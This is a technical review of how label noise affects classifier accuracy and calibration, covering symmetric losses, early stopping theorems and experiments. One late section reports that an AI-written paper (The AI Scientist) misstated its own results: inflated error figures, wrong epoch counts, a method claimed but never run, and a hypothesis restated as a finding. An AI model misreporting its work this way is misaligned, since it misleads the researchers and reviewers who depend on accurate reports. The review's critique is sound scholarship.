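where V measures the capacity of the family of classifiers, c′ is another constant, and logarithmic factors are left out. The family must include the best classifier for the noisy labels. With ten classes and ε = 4%, the unavoidable part is 3.6% in the lower bound and 4% in the upper one, so no other method can do much better in the worst case.

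Because of the κ in the second term, n has to grow in proportion to 1/κ² to keep that term constant. With ten classes and symmetric noise, 40% noise requires about 3 times as many examples as clean labels, and 80% noise requires 81 times as many.

Human labelling errors may leave very few inputs with zero signal. For the version of CIFAR-10N with 40% wrong labels, Zhu and colleagues trained two linear classifiers on DINOv2 features, one with clean labels and one with noisy labels, and compared their predicted probabilities. They estimate that the signal is zero for at most 4% of images. This would explain how their simple classifier reached 95.7% accuracy when trained on these labels, but the estimate relies on the same features, so it is not independent evidence.

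### When is it right to ignore the noise?

One limit of the case for ignoring the noise is that the lower bound assumes a learner who knows nothing about how the errors arise. A learner who knew that annotators label 30% of cats as dogs could divide the noisy cat probability of 0.42 by 0.7 to recover the correct 0.6. Better methods are therefore possible, but they need information about the noise that the noisy labels alone may not provide.

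The other limit is capacity. For a deep network that can fit any set of labels, V is so large compared with n that the upper bound is uninformative. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks often overfit when all their layers are trained on noisy labels. They therefore ignore the noise only when fitting a simple classifier to frozen features, where memorising the noisy labels is difficult.

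### Losses with the same target

Another approach is to choose a loss that has the same target with clean and noisy labels. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if its values for all K possible labels add up to a constant, whatever the network's output:

L(f(x), 1) + … + L(f(x), K) = C.

The proof that such a loss is robust to symmetric noise is short. Let R be a model's risk on clean labels. A label stays correct with probability 1 − ω, and otherwise becomes one of the wrong classes, whose losses add up to C minus the loss for the correct class. The risk on noisy labels is therefore

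R̃ = (1 − ω)R + (ω/(K − 1))(C − R) = (1 − ωK/(K − 1))R + Cω/(K − 1).

This has the same factor as Olmin and Lindsten's lemma, but here it preserves the order of models instead of classes. The model with the lowest clean risk also has the lowest noisy risk as long as ω is below (K − 1)/K. Counting mistakes is a symmetric loss, so accuracy on noisy validation labels ranks networks correctly under symmetric noise.

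Mean absolute error is symmetric too. If the model gives the labelled class probability p, the loss is 2 − 2p, which sums to 2K − 2 over all K labels. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its sum grows without limit as any one probability approaches zero.

For simple non-uniform noise, Ghosh and colleagues' result also requires the best model to have a clean risk of zero. Under this noise, the noisy risk gives less weight to inputs with more label errors, which matters if a model has to trade mistakes on some inputs against mistakes on others. For class-dependent noise, the result requires the same condition, and examples of each class must also keep their correct label more often than they receive any one wrong label.

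### Do robust losses improve accuracy?

According to Proposition 3.1, cross-entropy leads to the right class under simple non-uniform noise, so in theory a symmetric loss has no advantage there, but in practice the difference can be large. When Ghosh and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with 60% symmetric noise, those trained with mean absolute error, a symmetric loss, reached 98.0% accuracy, while those trained with cross-entropy reached 58.9%.

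Symmetry does not seem to be the whole reason. Squared error is strictly proper and not symmetric, yet it reached 97.7% in the same test and nearly matched mean absolute error on CIFAR-10. But on three of the four text data sets, it did about as badly as cross-entropy or worse.

A better explanation is that the two losses have different gradients. If the network gives the labelled class a probability p, cross-entropy pushes the score of that class up with strength 1 − p, and mean absolute error with strength 2p(1 − p). For a wrong label with a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99 with cross-entropy but only about 0.02 with mean absolute error. Labels to which the network gives a low probability therefore have little effect on training with mean absolute error.

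Mean absolute error can also ignore correct labels. With 100 classes, every label begins with a probability of about 0.01, so training barely starts. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) measures this effect and proposes a remedy called α-MAE. Any loss can be made symmetric by subtracting its average over all possible labels. Applied to cross-entropy, this gives a loss that weights every example equally, however well the network fits it. α-MAE mixes that loss with mean absolute error. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

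| Data | Cross-entropy | Mean absolute error | α-MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 93.5% | 88.8% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 69.7% | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | 75.4% | 58.7% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 77.3% | 16.7% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 47.8% | 7.3% | 65.9% |

α-MAE fixes most of the underfitting, but early stopping gives similar results without a special loss. At 40% symmetric noise, Chen and colleagues' early-stopped networks were ahead of α-MAE by about two points on CIFAR-10 and less than one on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 with 40% class-dependent noise they were ahead by 12 points, though with a larger network.

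### Can a robust loss still overfit?

Olmin and Lindsten tested whether a symmetric loss prevents networks from memorising their training labels. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 units on MNIST, with 0%, 30% and 50% symmetric label noise. With cross-entropy, the networks fitted nearly all the training labels within 500 epochs, and their test accuracy fell whenever the labels were noisy. With mean absolute error and random starting weights, test accuracy stayed high for thousands of epochs, so the loss appeared to protect the networks from overfitting.

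They then repeated the training with mean absolute error, but started from the weights of the networks that had overfitted with cross-entropy. These networks stayed overfitted, with high accuracy on the noisy training labels and much lower accuracy on the test set. Their training loss was also lower than that of the randomly initialised networks, so the randomly initialised networks must have been stuck in local minima, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss although lower losses exist elsewhere.

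The theory of robust losses concerns the lowest possible risk with unlimited data. On a finite training set, mean absolute error is lowest when the network fits every label, including the wrong ones. The networks with random starting weights did well because training failed to find that solution. This is probably because a wrong label that starts with a low probability has little effect on the weights. Once the network has memorised a wrong label, there is almost no loss left to reduce, so training does not move the network away from it.

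## Should the predicted probabilities survive label noise, in theory?

Evenly spread noise moves the class probabilities closer together without changing their order, so the predicted class stays the same but its probability changes. Olmin and Lindsten prove that neither ordinary nor robust losses guarantee calibrated predictions after such noise. Other researchers prove that networks with early stopping recover the true probabilities. Both results are correct because they refer to different labels.

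### Why the noisy probabilities are too low

Like redrawing labels at random, evenly spread noise replaces a share u = ωK/(K − 1) of an input's clean probabilities with a uniform guess:

g̃ = (1 − u)g + u·(1/K, …, 1/K).

Proposition 3.2 states that g̃ has a higher average entropy than g. Entropy, −Σₖ gₖ log gₖ, measures uncertainty. It is zero when one class is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. It is strictly concave, so a mixture of two different distributions has more entropy than the weighted average of their entropies. Here g̃ mixes g with the uniform distribution, which has the highest entropy, so g̃ must have more entropy than g. In the earlier example with ten classes, 40% noise and a picture that shows a cat with probability 0.9, entropy rises from 0.50 to 1.69, out of a possible 2.30.

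A model whose predictions have higher entropy can still be calibrated. For example, if all classes are equally common, a model that always gives them equal probabilities is calibrated. Olmin and Lindsten therefore need a separate argument for Proposition 3.3, which states that g̃ is not calibrated to the clean labels.

The argument follows the most probable class, M. Its clean probability is at least 1/K, so mixing in a uniform guess can only lower it:

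g_M − g̃_M = u(g_M − 1/K).

Inputs that share the same noisy probabilities can have different clean probabilities, because the noise rate can depend on the input. With two classes, a noisy probability of 0.7 for "cat" could come from a certain cat with 30% noise or from an ambiguous picture with no noise. But none of these inputs has a clean probability below 0.7, so the gaps between clean and noisy probabilities cannot cancel out. If the two kinds of picture are equally common, predictions with 70% confidence are right 85% of the time.

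If a picture shows a cat with probability 90%, a network that had learned the noisy probabilities perfectly would give "cat" a probability of only 54%. Its prediction of "cat" would be right for 90% of such pictures, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 36 points. Even a picture that certainly shows a cat would get only 60%, so someone who acts only on predictions above 80% would never act.

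Under symmetric noise, the same formula gives the gap for a whole test set. If a network is calibrated to the noisy labels, its average confidence equals its accuracy on those labels. Subtracting this from its clean accuracy A gives

A − confidence = u(A − 1/K).

With ten classes and a clean accuracy of 90%, the network is underconfident by 18 percentage points at 20% noise and by 36 at 40%. The gap grows with accuracy and equals the flip probability for a network that is always right.

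### What robust losses give up

A robust loss keeps the same target when the labels are noisy, but Proposition 3.4 shows that no robust loss is strictly proper. If a loss were both, its only minimiser would be g on clean labels and g̃ on noisy ones. Robustness would also require g to minimise the noisy risk, which is possible only if g and g̃ are equal.

The target of a robust loss could still be calibrated, since calibration is a weaker condition than recovering g. Olmin and Lindsten therefore ask which losses have only calibrated risk minimisers, whatever the data. All strictly proper losses have this property on clean labels, but Proposition 3.5 shows that symmetric losses do not.

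With two classes, the expected value of a symmetric loss for an input with clean probability g is

(2g − 1)·L(f, 1) + C(1 − g).

The output f appears only in L(f, 1). The best output minimises L(f, 1) if g is above one half, whether g is 0.51 or 0.99, and maximises it if g is below one half. The best model therefore needs only two output values, one on each side of the decision boundary.

Such a model is calibrated only if each of its two values happens to match the frequency of the class on its side. Olmin and Lindsten show that this match is lost if every clean probability moves a little towards one half, because the frequencies change while the best outputs stay the same. For mean absolute error, the two outputs are 1 and 0, so the best model is overconfident about ambiguous pictures, whereas cross-entropy with noisy labels leads to underconfidence.

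The exception is a task in which the class of every input is certain. The true probabilities are then all 0 or 1, and exactly these values minimise mean absolute error even with noisy labels, while minimising cross-entropy gives the correct class too low a probability. This is consistent with Proposition 3.5, which only rules out a guarantee for all data. For very clear photographs, a symmetric loss may therefore have the better minimiser, although training often fails to reach it.

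Olmin and Lindsten also examine a loss proposed by Xu and colleagues in 2019, which is robust to symmetric noise but is not itself symmetric. With two classes, one of its minimisers gives class 1 a probability of 1 for every input that is more likely than average to belong to that class. If 10% of scans show a tumour, this minimiser would give a tumour probability of 100% to a scan with a 15% chance of showing one.

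### Early-stopped networks that recover probabilities

The first positive result comes from Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*. They study two classes, labelled −1 and +1, and inputs of length at most 1. They assume nothing else about the data, so the labels can be as random as one likes. The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units:

f(x) = (c/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x).

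The signs aⱼ are random and fixed, c is a small constant, and gradient descent trains only the weights wⱼ. The network gives class +1 the probability q(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))). Training minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), which is cross-entropy for two classes.

Let p(x) be the true probability of the label +1, R(f) the network's risk and R* the lowest risk that any function can reach. Then

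R(f) − R* ≥ 2·E[(q(X) − p(X))²] ≥ ½·(excess error)²,

where the excess error is how much more often the network is wrong than the best possible classifier. A network with nearly the lowest risk therefore has nearly the right probabilities and nearly the best accuracy. If its risk is 0.02 above the minimum, for example, its probabilities are off by at most 10 points in root mean square, and its excess error is at most 20 points.

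These inequalities restate older results. The new part of the proof shows that gradient descent with early stopping brings the risk close to R*. Ji and colleagues bound the excess risk with three main terms:

- how well an infinitely wide network with fixed random features can represent p(x);
- how far training still is from a low training loss, which shrinks with more steps;
- how much the training set can mislead the network, which shrinks with more data but can grow as the weights move away from their starting values.

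Early stopping balances the last two terms. If the width and the number of steps grow at suitable rates with the number of examples n, the network's probabilities converge to the true ones.

The required width is far beyond any real network. The version of the theorem that doesn't require knowing in advance how far the weights should move uses a width of n^((40/3)(1−ξ)) and n^(1−ξ)/8 steps, for any ξ between 0 and 1. With ξ = ½ and 10,000 examples, that gives about 5 × 10²⁶ hidden units and 12 very large steps. Training also stops before the network starts to learn its own features, so the theorem describes lazy training.

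Ji and colleagues prove that a simpler kind of classifier than a network cannot fit every label and still be optimal. They do not prove that networks need early stopping. The classifier's inputs are points on a line, and between two neighbouring training points with the same label it always predicts that label. If 20% of the labels are wrong, both neighbours are wrongly labelled in about 4% of cases, and the classifier is then wrong everywhere between them. More data bring the points closer together but do not make such pairs rarer. In higher dimensions, a classifier may be able to fit wrong labels with less effect on other inputs.

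### What happens without stopping

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, compare early stopping with training to convergence. Their model has a linear score w·x and at least as many weights as training examples. The inputs follow a normal distribution, and the labels follow

P(y | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−y·w*·x))

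for some true weights w*. The labels are uncertain even for someone who knows w*, yet with so many weights the model can fit all of them.

One of their theorems ends training as soon as the training loss is as low as the true weights would make it. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the excess logistic risk is then at most

‖w*‖·(k/n + √(Σ_{i>k} λᵢ / n)),

where λᵢ is the variance of the inputs along their i-th main direction, and k can be any whole number. The term k/n is the cost of learning the weights along k strong directions, and the other term is the cost of the remaining weak ones. If λᵢ falls as 1/i², the best choice of k makes the bound shrink in proportion to n^(−2/3). By the same inequalities as before, the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones. In practice nobody could use this stopping rule, because it depends on w*, so the theorem shows only that a good stopping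 time exists.

Without early stopping, w converges in direction, but its length grows without limit. Once the model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all the scores always lowers the training loss. A score of 2 means a probability of 88%, a score of 4 means 98% and a score of 8 means 99.97%. All the probabilities approach 0 or 1.

Wu and colleagues prove that, in this limit, the logistic risk on new data goes to infinity, because the model assigns ever higher probability to its wrong predictions. They also prove that the model's calibration error, the mean squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities, stays above a positive constant however many examples there are. Despite these failures in the probabilities, the predicted classes may still become as accurate as possible.

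Fitting every label can also greatly increase the number of examples needed to predict classes accurately. Wu and colleagues consider n training examples with roughly n log n input directions, only a few of which matter for the label. Any linear classifier that fits all the training labels then has an excess error of at least about 1/√(log n). Ignoring constants, reducing this to 10 percentage points would take about 10⁴³ examples. With early stopping, the excess error falls as a power of n. Their more general theorem gives a rate of n^(−1/4) in favourable cases, and at that rate 10,000 examples would be enough.

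They also compare early stopping with ℓ₂ regularisation (weight decay) of strength μ. Training for t steps of size η corresponds to μ = 1/(ηt), so 1,000 steps of size 0.1 correspond to μ = 0.01. For any smooth convex loss, the two solutions differ in direction by at most 45 degrees, and the early-stopped weights are between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the regularised ones.

This range is too wide to guarantee similar probabilities, which depend on the length of w. A score of 1 gives a probability of 73%, but a score of 3.4 gives 97%. Wu and colleagues note that their risk bounds also extend to ℓ₂ regularisation, and this is better evidence that the penalty can protect probabilities. If training continues on data that the model can fit perfectly, the distance between the two solutions shrinks to zero under a common condition on the data. In a counterexample with two data points, the distance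 grows without limit.

### Probabilities of which labels?

In both positive results, the "true" probabilities are those of the training labels. Ji and colleagues allow these to take any values, so their theorem also covers noisy labels, but the network then recovers g̃, which is not calibrated to the clean labels (Proposition 3.3). Ideal early stopping therefore gives the right probability that an annotator would label a picture "cat", but underestimates the probability that the picture shows a cat.

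The theorem for logistic regression is harder to extend to noisy labels. If labels flip with probability ω, the probability of a noisy label always lies between ω and 1 − ω. A logistic model's probabilities approach 0 and 1 for inputs far from the boundary, so no choice of weights can match the noisy-label probabilities everywhere. Wu and colleagues can still bound the logistic risk relative to the best available weights, but the bound no longer implies anything about calibration.

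*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) studies this situation for two clusters of normally distributed points with randomly flipped labels. The weights with the lowest logistic risk still point in the same direction as the best classifier, so they predict the same classes. But they are shorter than the weights clean labels would give, which makes the predicted probabilities too close to 1/2.

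Buna and colleagues prove that if the variances of the inputs decline quickly enough, stopping training at a suitable time makes the excess error fall as fast as any method can achieve, up to constants. When the variances decline as i^(−2a), the rate is n^(−2a/(2a+1)). Linear classifiers that fit every label achieve a rate no better than 1/log n when the inputs have about n log n entries. These guarantees cover accuracy but not the predicted probabilities.

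### From underconfidence to overconfidence

If training continues past the ideal stopping point, memorisation tends to push confidence up. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) found in *The Calibration Generalization Gap* that networks trained with cross-entropy usually stay well calibrated on their own training labels. They also found that the difference between test and training ECE was no larger than the difference between test and training error. Both findings are empirical rather than proven, but they held across several architectures.

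In one of their experiments, a vision transformer learned to tell cars from trucks using 10,000 images with no added label noise. Early in training, its test error was above 20% but its ECE was below 5%. The test ECE then began to rise while the test error was still falling, and ended close to the test error. One would expect this from a network that assigns nearly 100% confidence to every prediction, since at 100% confidence the ECE equals the error rate.

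Label noise makes both problems larger. Chen and colleagues did not report confidence for their CIFAR-10 networks, but we can estimate it roughly from the networks' accuracies. The table assumes that the network at the chosen epoch is perfectly calibrated to the noisy labels and that the network at the last epoch is completely certain.

| Symmetric noise | Accuracy, chosen epoch | Assumed confidence | Accuracy, last epoch | Assumed confidence |
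|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.6% | 75.0% | 86.3% | 100% |
| 40% | 90.1% | 54.5% | 74.2% | 100% |
| 60% | 82.5% | 34.2% | 59.2% | 100% |

At 40% noise, the early-stopped network would be underconfident by 36 points and the fully trained one overconfident by 26. Under these assumptions, early stopping gives better accuracy but worse calibration to clean labels at all three noise levels. Real networks are likely to fall between these extremes. *ProSelfLC* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2022) does report that under heavy noise, a network's confidence is much lower than its accuracy before it starts to fit the wrong labels.

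### Two inferences about when to stop

If confidence starts below accuracy and ends above it, the two must be equal at some point in between. Clean calibration error may therefore dip partway through memorisation. This is an inference from the two effects, not part of any of these theorems. A low ECE at that point would not mean that the individual probabilities were right, since opposite errors within a bin cancel. A noisy validation set would not help to find the dip, because it measures calibration to the noisy labels.

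ECE can also look unchanged when the noise rate varies, because it counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on clean labels was overconfident by 6.6 points, with an ECE of 7.0%. With 10% symmetric noise it was underconfident by 4.6 points, with an ECE of 6.4%. At 40% noise it was underconfident by 24.3 points, with an ECE of 24.4%. Each noisy result comes from a single run. The training program also adjusted the confidence using noisy labels, so the network's training may not account for the whole shift towards underconfidence.

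Some networks probably also need early stopping for their probabilities but not for their accuracy. In the logistic regression of Wu and colleagues, training to convergence always spoils the probabilities but may leave the predicted classes correct. The large image classifiers that memorised every random label without losing accuracy could behave the same way, but Boncoraglio and Zdeborová did not measure their calibration.

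On a two-class task with 10% wrong labels, a network whose accuracy stayed at 80% throughout training would be underconfident by 6 points if training stopped while it was calibrated to the noisy labels, and overconfident by 20 points if training continued until it was completely certain. Stopping early is clearly better here, unlike in the table above, because the noise is mild and the network makes many mistakes even without memorising.

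The epoch with the lowest validation loss need not have the best-calibrated probabilities or separate the classes best. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss into calibration error, which an ideal adjustment of the outputs could remove, and refinement error, which remains because the network cannot fully distinguish the classes. In an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their minima at different epochs, and the epoch with the lowest total loss minimised neither.

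They explain this with a linear classifier on two normal clusters. The length of the weight vector w, measured relative to the spread of the inputs, determines how confident the model is. The direction of w determines an "expertise level" a, and the error rate is Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model is calibrated only when the length of w equals a, which is 2.56 for an error rate of 10%. Doubling the length leaves the error rate unchanged but makes every prediction too extreme. Training does not ensure that w reaches its best direction and the right length at the same time.

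### How limited data change the picture

Olmin and Lindsten's propositions concern the risk minimiser, so they assume unlimited data. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that logistic regression is overconfident even when its model of the labels is correct and there are many more examples than weights. A model can therefore be overconfident without being large enough to memorise its training set.

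The linear classifier of Berta and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose that the best weights have length 2 and that limited data add an error of length 0.5 at right angles to them. The error increases the length of the estimated weights to √(2² + 0.5²) = 2.06, which makes the model more confident, and lowers the expertise level to 2²/2.06 = 1.94, which makes it less accurate.

With noisy labels, this effect would partly offset the underconfidence that Proposition 3.3 predicts, so a real early-stopped network may be less underconfident than one that has learned g̃ exactly. However, the effect can reverse. Bai and colleagues found another way of turning scores into probabilities, with a matching loss, that makes the classifier underconfident at some probability levels.

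### When the errors are uneven

Olmin and Lindsten assume that errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. They argue that their negative results also apply to more complicated noise, since a guarantee that fails in a special case cannot hold in general. They are right about the guarantee, but uneven noise does not always make the probabilities too cautious.

Suppose a blurred picture shows a cat with probability 0.6 and a dog with probability 0.4, and annotators mislabel half of such dogs as cats. The probability that the picture is labelled "cat" is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A network that learns this probability is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and its predictions have lower entropy than the clean probabilities.

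Noise can even leave a model calibrated to the clean labels by accident, with the wrong probability for every picture. Suppose that the data also contain an equal number of pictures that clearly show cats, and that annotators label 20% of these as dogs. The noisy probability of "cat" is 0.8 for these pictures as well. Among all the pictures with 80% confidence, half are certainly cats and each of the others has a 60% chance of being a cat, so the predictions are right 80% of the time.

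### When no single clean label exists

Annotators may also disagree because a picture is ambiguous. Suppose 54% of them call a picture a cat. It could be the picture from the earlier example, which shows a cat with probability 0.9 but has 40% label noise. It could also be so blurred that careful people disagree in these proportions. An early-stopped network would ideally give "cat" a probability of 54% in both cases. That is far too low for the noisy picture, but correct for the ambiguous one if the aim is to predict what a careful annotator would say.

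Tao and colleagues treat the full distribution of annotators' opinions as the correct target. A label from one randomly chosen annotator is then not noisy, and the theorem of Ji and colleagues guarantees the right probabilities. A majority vote discards this distribution, so a network that learns the voted labels perfectly will be fully confident even where annotators disagree. Tao and colleagues prove that the error of a model calibrated to majority votes does not shrink and generally grows as disagreement increases. Their proof assumes that the model is about equally confident on clear and ambiguous inputs.

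Voting therefore helps when annotators make careless mistakes, but can cause overconfidence when the inputs are ambiguous. It is not always possible to tell from the labels alone which problem a data set has. A later biopsy might settle what a medical scan showed, but there may be nothing to check a blurred photograph of an animal against.

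## What do measurements of calibration under label noise show?

Many experiments measure the accuracy of networks trained on noisy labels, but few also measure their calibration. The best-known evidence that regularisation improves calibration comes from networks trained on clean labels. The few direct measurements with noisy labels mostly show underconfidence, as the theory predicts for a network that has learned the noisy labels without memorising them.

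### Pre-training and calibration on clean labels

Hendrycks and colleagues tested calibration separately from label corruption. They trained 40-layer wide residual networks on clean labels, starting either from random weights or from weights pre-trained on Downsampled ImageNet. Their main measure was the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error,

√E[(P(Ŷ = Y | C) − C)²],

where Ŷ is the predicted class and C is the network's confidence. Squaring the gaps gives extra weight to large ones. They also averaged the absolute gaps, as ECE does, but put 100 predictions in each bin instead of dividing the confidence scale into equal parts. Besides CIFAR, they used Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, and removed those classes from the pre-training data.

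| Measure and starting weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS error, from scratch | 6.4% | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| RMS error, pre-trained | 2.9% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| Mean absolute gap, from scratch | 2.9% | 10.3% | 7.0% |
| Mean absolute gap, pre-trained | 1.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% |

Pre-training at least halved the RMS error on all three data sets. The source of the pre-training images made little difference, since pre-training on scene photographs from Places365 gave an RMS error of 3.1% on CIFAR-10. The pre-trained networks were also better at giving low confidence to images unlike any in the training set. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the chance that a familiar image got higher confidence than an unfamiliar one rose from 69% to 83%.

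As in the label-corruption experiment, the two groups trained for different numbers of epochs. The pre-trained networks trained for 10 on CIFAR and 20 on Tiny ImageNet, and the others for 100. Longer training tends to raise confidence, so part of the improvement in calibration may come from shorter training.

An experiment in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* illustrates how much training length can affect calibration. The experiment fine-tuned ModernBERT-large, a pre-trained language model with about 395 million weights, to choose among named options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. With 143 examples and no added noise, increasing the number of weight updates from 12 to about 160 raised accuracy by 1.9 points, but it also raised ECE from 6.7% to 20.6%. Both versions started from the same pre-trained weights, so pre-training alone does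 not keep a network calibrated.

Hendrycks and colleagues reported only classification error for the networks they trained on corrupted labels. The theory suggests that the calibration results would have looked very different. A network with 90% clean accuracy that is calibrated to labels of which 40% have been redrawn at random is underconfident by 32 points, about nine times the 3.5 points by which pre-training lowered the RMS calibration error on CIFAR-10. Brief fine-tuning limits memorisation, so it might even leave the network closer to these underconfident probabilities.

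### Confidence before and after memorisation

In Olmin and Lindsten's two-class example, the early-stopped network trained with 20% of the labels flipped kept a clean accuracy of 0.984 but became visibly less certain. They show this with maps of the predicted probabilities rather than a calibration error. If the network was calibrated to the noisy labels, it was underconfident on clean labels by 0.4 × (0.984 − 0.5), or about 19 points.

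An 18-layer residual network was trained on CIFAR-100 with ordinary cross-entropy and 20% or 40% symmetric label noise, and its confidence was measured throughout training. Before the network began to fit the wrong labels, its accuracy on clean test images was far above its confidence. The gap was wider at 40% noise than at 20%, and it was largest at about iteration 21,000, just as memorisation began.

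By the end of training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the test images was small, but the network was underconfident on correctly labelled training images and overconfident on mislabelled ones. A smaller network, ShuffleNetV2, showed the same pattern. This fits the inference that memorisation raises confidence until it meets or exceeds accuracy, at which point opposite errors can cancel out in the average.

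The curves also exaggerate the early gap, because they measure confidence by entropy:

1 − H(p)/log K,

where H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. If a network gives one of 100 classes a probability of 0.6 and spreads the rest evenly, this measure is only 0.45. The small gap at the end of training appeared with both this measure and the usual one.

### A pre-trained language model with noisy labels

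The most complete figures come from the ModernBERT experiments. A large language model wrote the 2,818 training messages, the 1,065 test messages and their labels. The researchers corrupted only the training labels and fine-tuned for four epochs. Besides symmetric noise, they tried "confusable-pair" noise, which replaces the correct option with the one that models trained on clean labels most often confuse it with.

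| Training noise | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| Symmetric, 10% | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| Symmetric, 20% | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| Symmetric, 40% | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 points | 24.4% |
| Confusable-pair, 20% | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 points | 8.9% |

With 10% symmetric noise, the pre-trained model's accuracy barely changed, but its average confidence fell by 11 points. At 40%, its accuracy fell by 9 points and its confidence by 40. A classifier based on counts of words and letter sequences lost 19.5 points of accuracy on the same labels. The pre-trained model's choices were thus much more robust to noise, even though its probabilities had become badly underconfident.

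The underconfidence is close to what the theory predicts. Most of the questions have between three and twelve options. For a model calibrated to the noisy labels, the formula gives gaps of roughly 8, 15 and 28 points at the three levels of symmetric noise. The measured gaps are about three points smaller at each level, perhaps because the model tends to be overconfident when no noise is added.

ECE was 8.9% under confusable-pair noise and 13.1% under symmetric noise at the same rate. It was lower under confusable-pair noise only because the model made more mistakes, which brought its accuracy closer to its low confidence. Average confidence was almost the same in the two runs, at most a point higher under confusable-pair noise. Ranking the two models by ECE would therefore favour the less accurate one.

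These are single runs, and the program adjusts confidence on noisy labels, which may explain part of the underconfidence. The test labels are also imperfect, since an independent language model disagreed with 3.5% of them. The experiment has no version of ModernBERT trained from random weights, so it cannot measure what pre-training contributes to calibration.

### A study written by an AI system

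One study reports that label noise makes networks overconfident, but an AI system wrote it and its evidence is weak. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe The AI Scientist, which uses language models to propose ideas, search the literature, run experiments and write papers. They gave it the theme of a workshop on the limits of deep learning, selected the most promising outputs at each stage, and submitted three unedited manuscripts to the workshop's reviewers. One of these is the study of label noise and calibration, which had already appeared in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025).

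The system trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It corrupted 10% to 50% of the training labels, either symmetrically or by changing each to the next class in the list. On CIFAR-10, the manuscript reports about 60% accuracy at 50% noise and an expected calibration error of up to 0.35. It concludes that label noise causes overconfidence, especially when the noise is class-dependent.

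Both workshop reviewers whose comments Yamada and colleagues print rated the manuscript a clear rejection. One could not see how the results supported the claim of overconfidence, and the other called the paper unfinished. Yamada and colleagues checked the manuscript against its code and figures and found further errors:

- The highest ECE in the figure for class-dependent noise is 0.23 or 0.24, not 0.35.
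- The networks trained for 20 or 30 epochs, not the 100 stated in the text.
- The manuscript claims that temperature scaling helped only slightly, but the system wrote the code for it and never used it.
- The manuscript refers to diagrams of confidence against accuracy that it does not include.

They also tested the function that computes ECE, and its results matched a standard implementation's. The plotted ECE values may therefore be correct even though the text misdescribes them.

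### Does training length explain the contrast?

The AI-written study does not establish overconfidence. ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, not its direction, and the manuscript does not show average confidence. Overconfidence was the hypothesis in the system's original proposal, and the manuscript repeats it as a finding. Memorisation raises confidence, so longer training would be a natural explanation for overconfidence after 100 epochs, but the study's runs were much shorter.

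The results for class-dependent noise may indicate underconfidence. ECE rose with the noise rate up to 40% and then fell. At 50% noise, half the examples in each class are labelled as the next class, so a network can do little better than guess between the two and should be right about half the time. Its ECE would be about 50%, twice the highest value in the figure, if it were always certain, but close to zero if it matched the noisy labels and gave each of the two classes a probability of about 50%. The fall in ECE fits the second case better, although partly memorising the training set could also produce a similar curve.

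The number of epochs is also a poor guide to how much a network has memorised, because memorisation depends on the step size, the network, the amount of data and regularisers such as weight decay, which the AI-written study used only in preliminary runs. A better test would record confidence minus accuracy and the share of wrong labels the network has fitted after every epoch.

### What is known about other regularisers?

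Mixup improves calibration on clean labels, and *On Mixup Training* (2019) attributes the benefit to the blended labels. The improvement disappeared when the researchers blended the images but kept the label of the nearer class. They also report that label smoothing improves calibration. Both methods make networks less confident, which helps when a network would otherwise be overconfident but could worsen underconfidence when labels are noisy and there is little memorisation.

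The evidence on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) comes from separate experiments on calibration and on noisy labels. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that SAM halved one measure of calibration error on CIFAR-10, from 0.52 to 0.26, in a 28-layer wide residual network. *SAMPa* (2024) tested a 32-layer network on the same data with 40% of the labels corrupted, and reports 89.8% accuracy with SAM and 84.2% with ordinary training. If that SAM network was calibrated to the noisy labels, its average confidence was about 35 percentage points below its accuracy.

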